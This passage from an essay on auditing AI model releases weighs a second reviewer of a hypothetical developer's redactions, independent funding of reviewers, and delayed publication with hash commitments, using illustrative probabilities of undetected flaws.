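For Calder 5, this person would read the nine missing passages, Thornbeck's full report and the public version, then judge whether each cut was necessary and whether the public text gave a fair impression of what was missing. This might take a few days, because they wouldn't repeat any tests. In the example where developers disguise half of the adverse reports, a second reviewer who caught and reversed 80% of the edits would lower the chance of a flaw after a clean report from 14% to about 9%.

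They couldn't get the chance of a flaw in a release that passed review below 7%, because they wouldn't find any flaws that the original reviewer had missed. Finding those would require a second full review. If another team caught half of the 60 missed flaws and had the same 5% false alarm rate, a release that passed both reviews would have about a 4% chance of a flaw. But the second team would also raise 38 more false alarms and might double the cost. If it used the same methods and missed the same flaws, it would add only false alarms.

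Each additional reader could leak the material or have it stolen, so the second reviewer should work in Calder's controlled environment and take nothing away. The reviewer needs enough expertise to recognise a dangerous detail and should have no reason to please Calder or Thornbeck, which rules out much of a small field. Calder shouldn't be the only one choosing the reviewer, and it would be better to pay the reviewer from a common fund than to have Calder pay.

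Publishing the sealed material later, with a hash commitment showing it was unaltered, would let anyone check the redactions. Thornbeck could promise to publish each passage after two years unless a named outsider agreed that it was still dangerous. Over many reviews, people could compare what reviewers had known with the flaws that emerged after release, and start to replace the invented 70% with a measured figure.

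Late publication can't help the bank, which has to decide now, and some passages may never be safe to publish. Someone also has to recheck every passage before publication. The prospect of publication might make Calder's staff more guarded in interviews, though it would also discourage Calder from redacting something just because it was embarrassing. Calder would probably object most to publishing its commercial secrets, but the industry changes quickly enough that competitors may have little use for them after two years.
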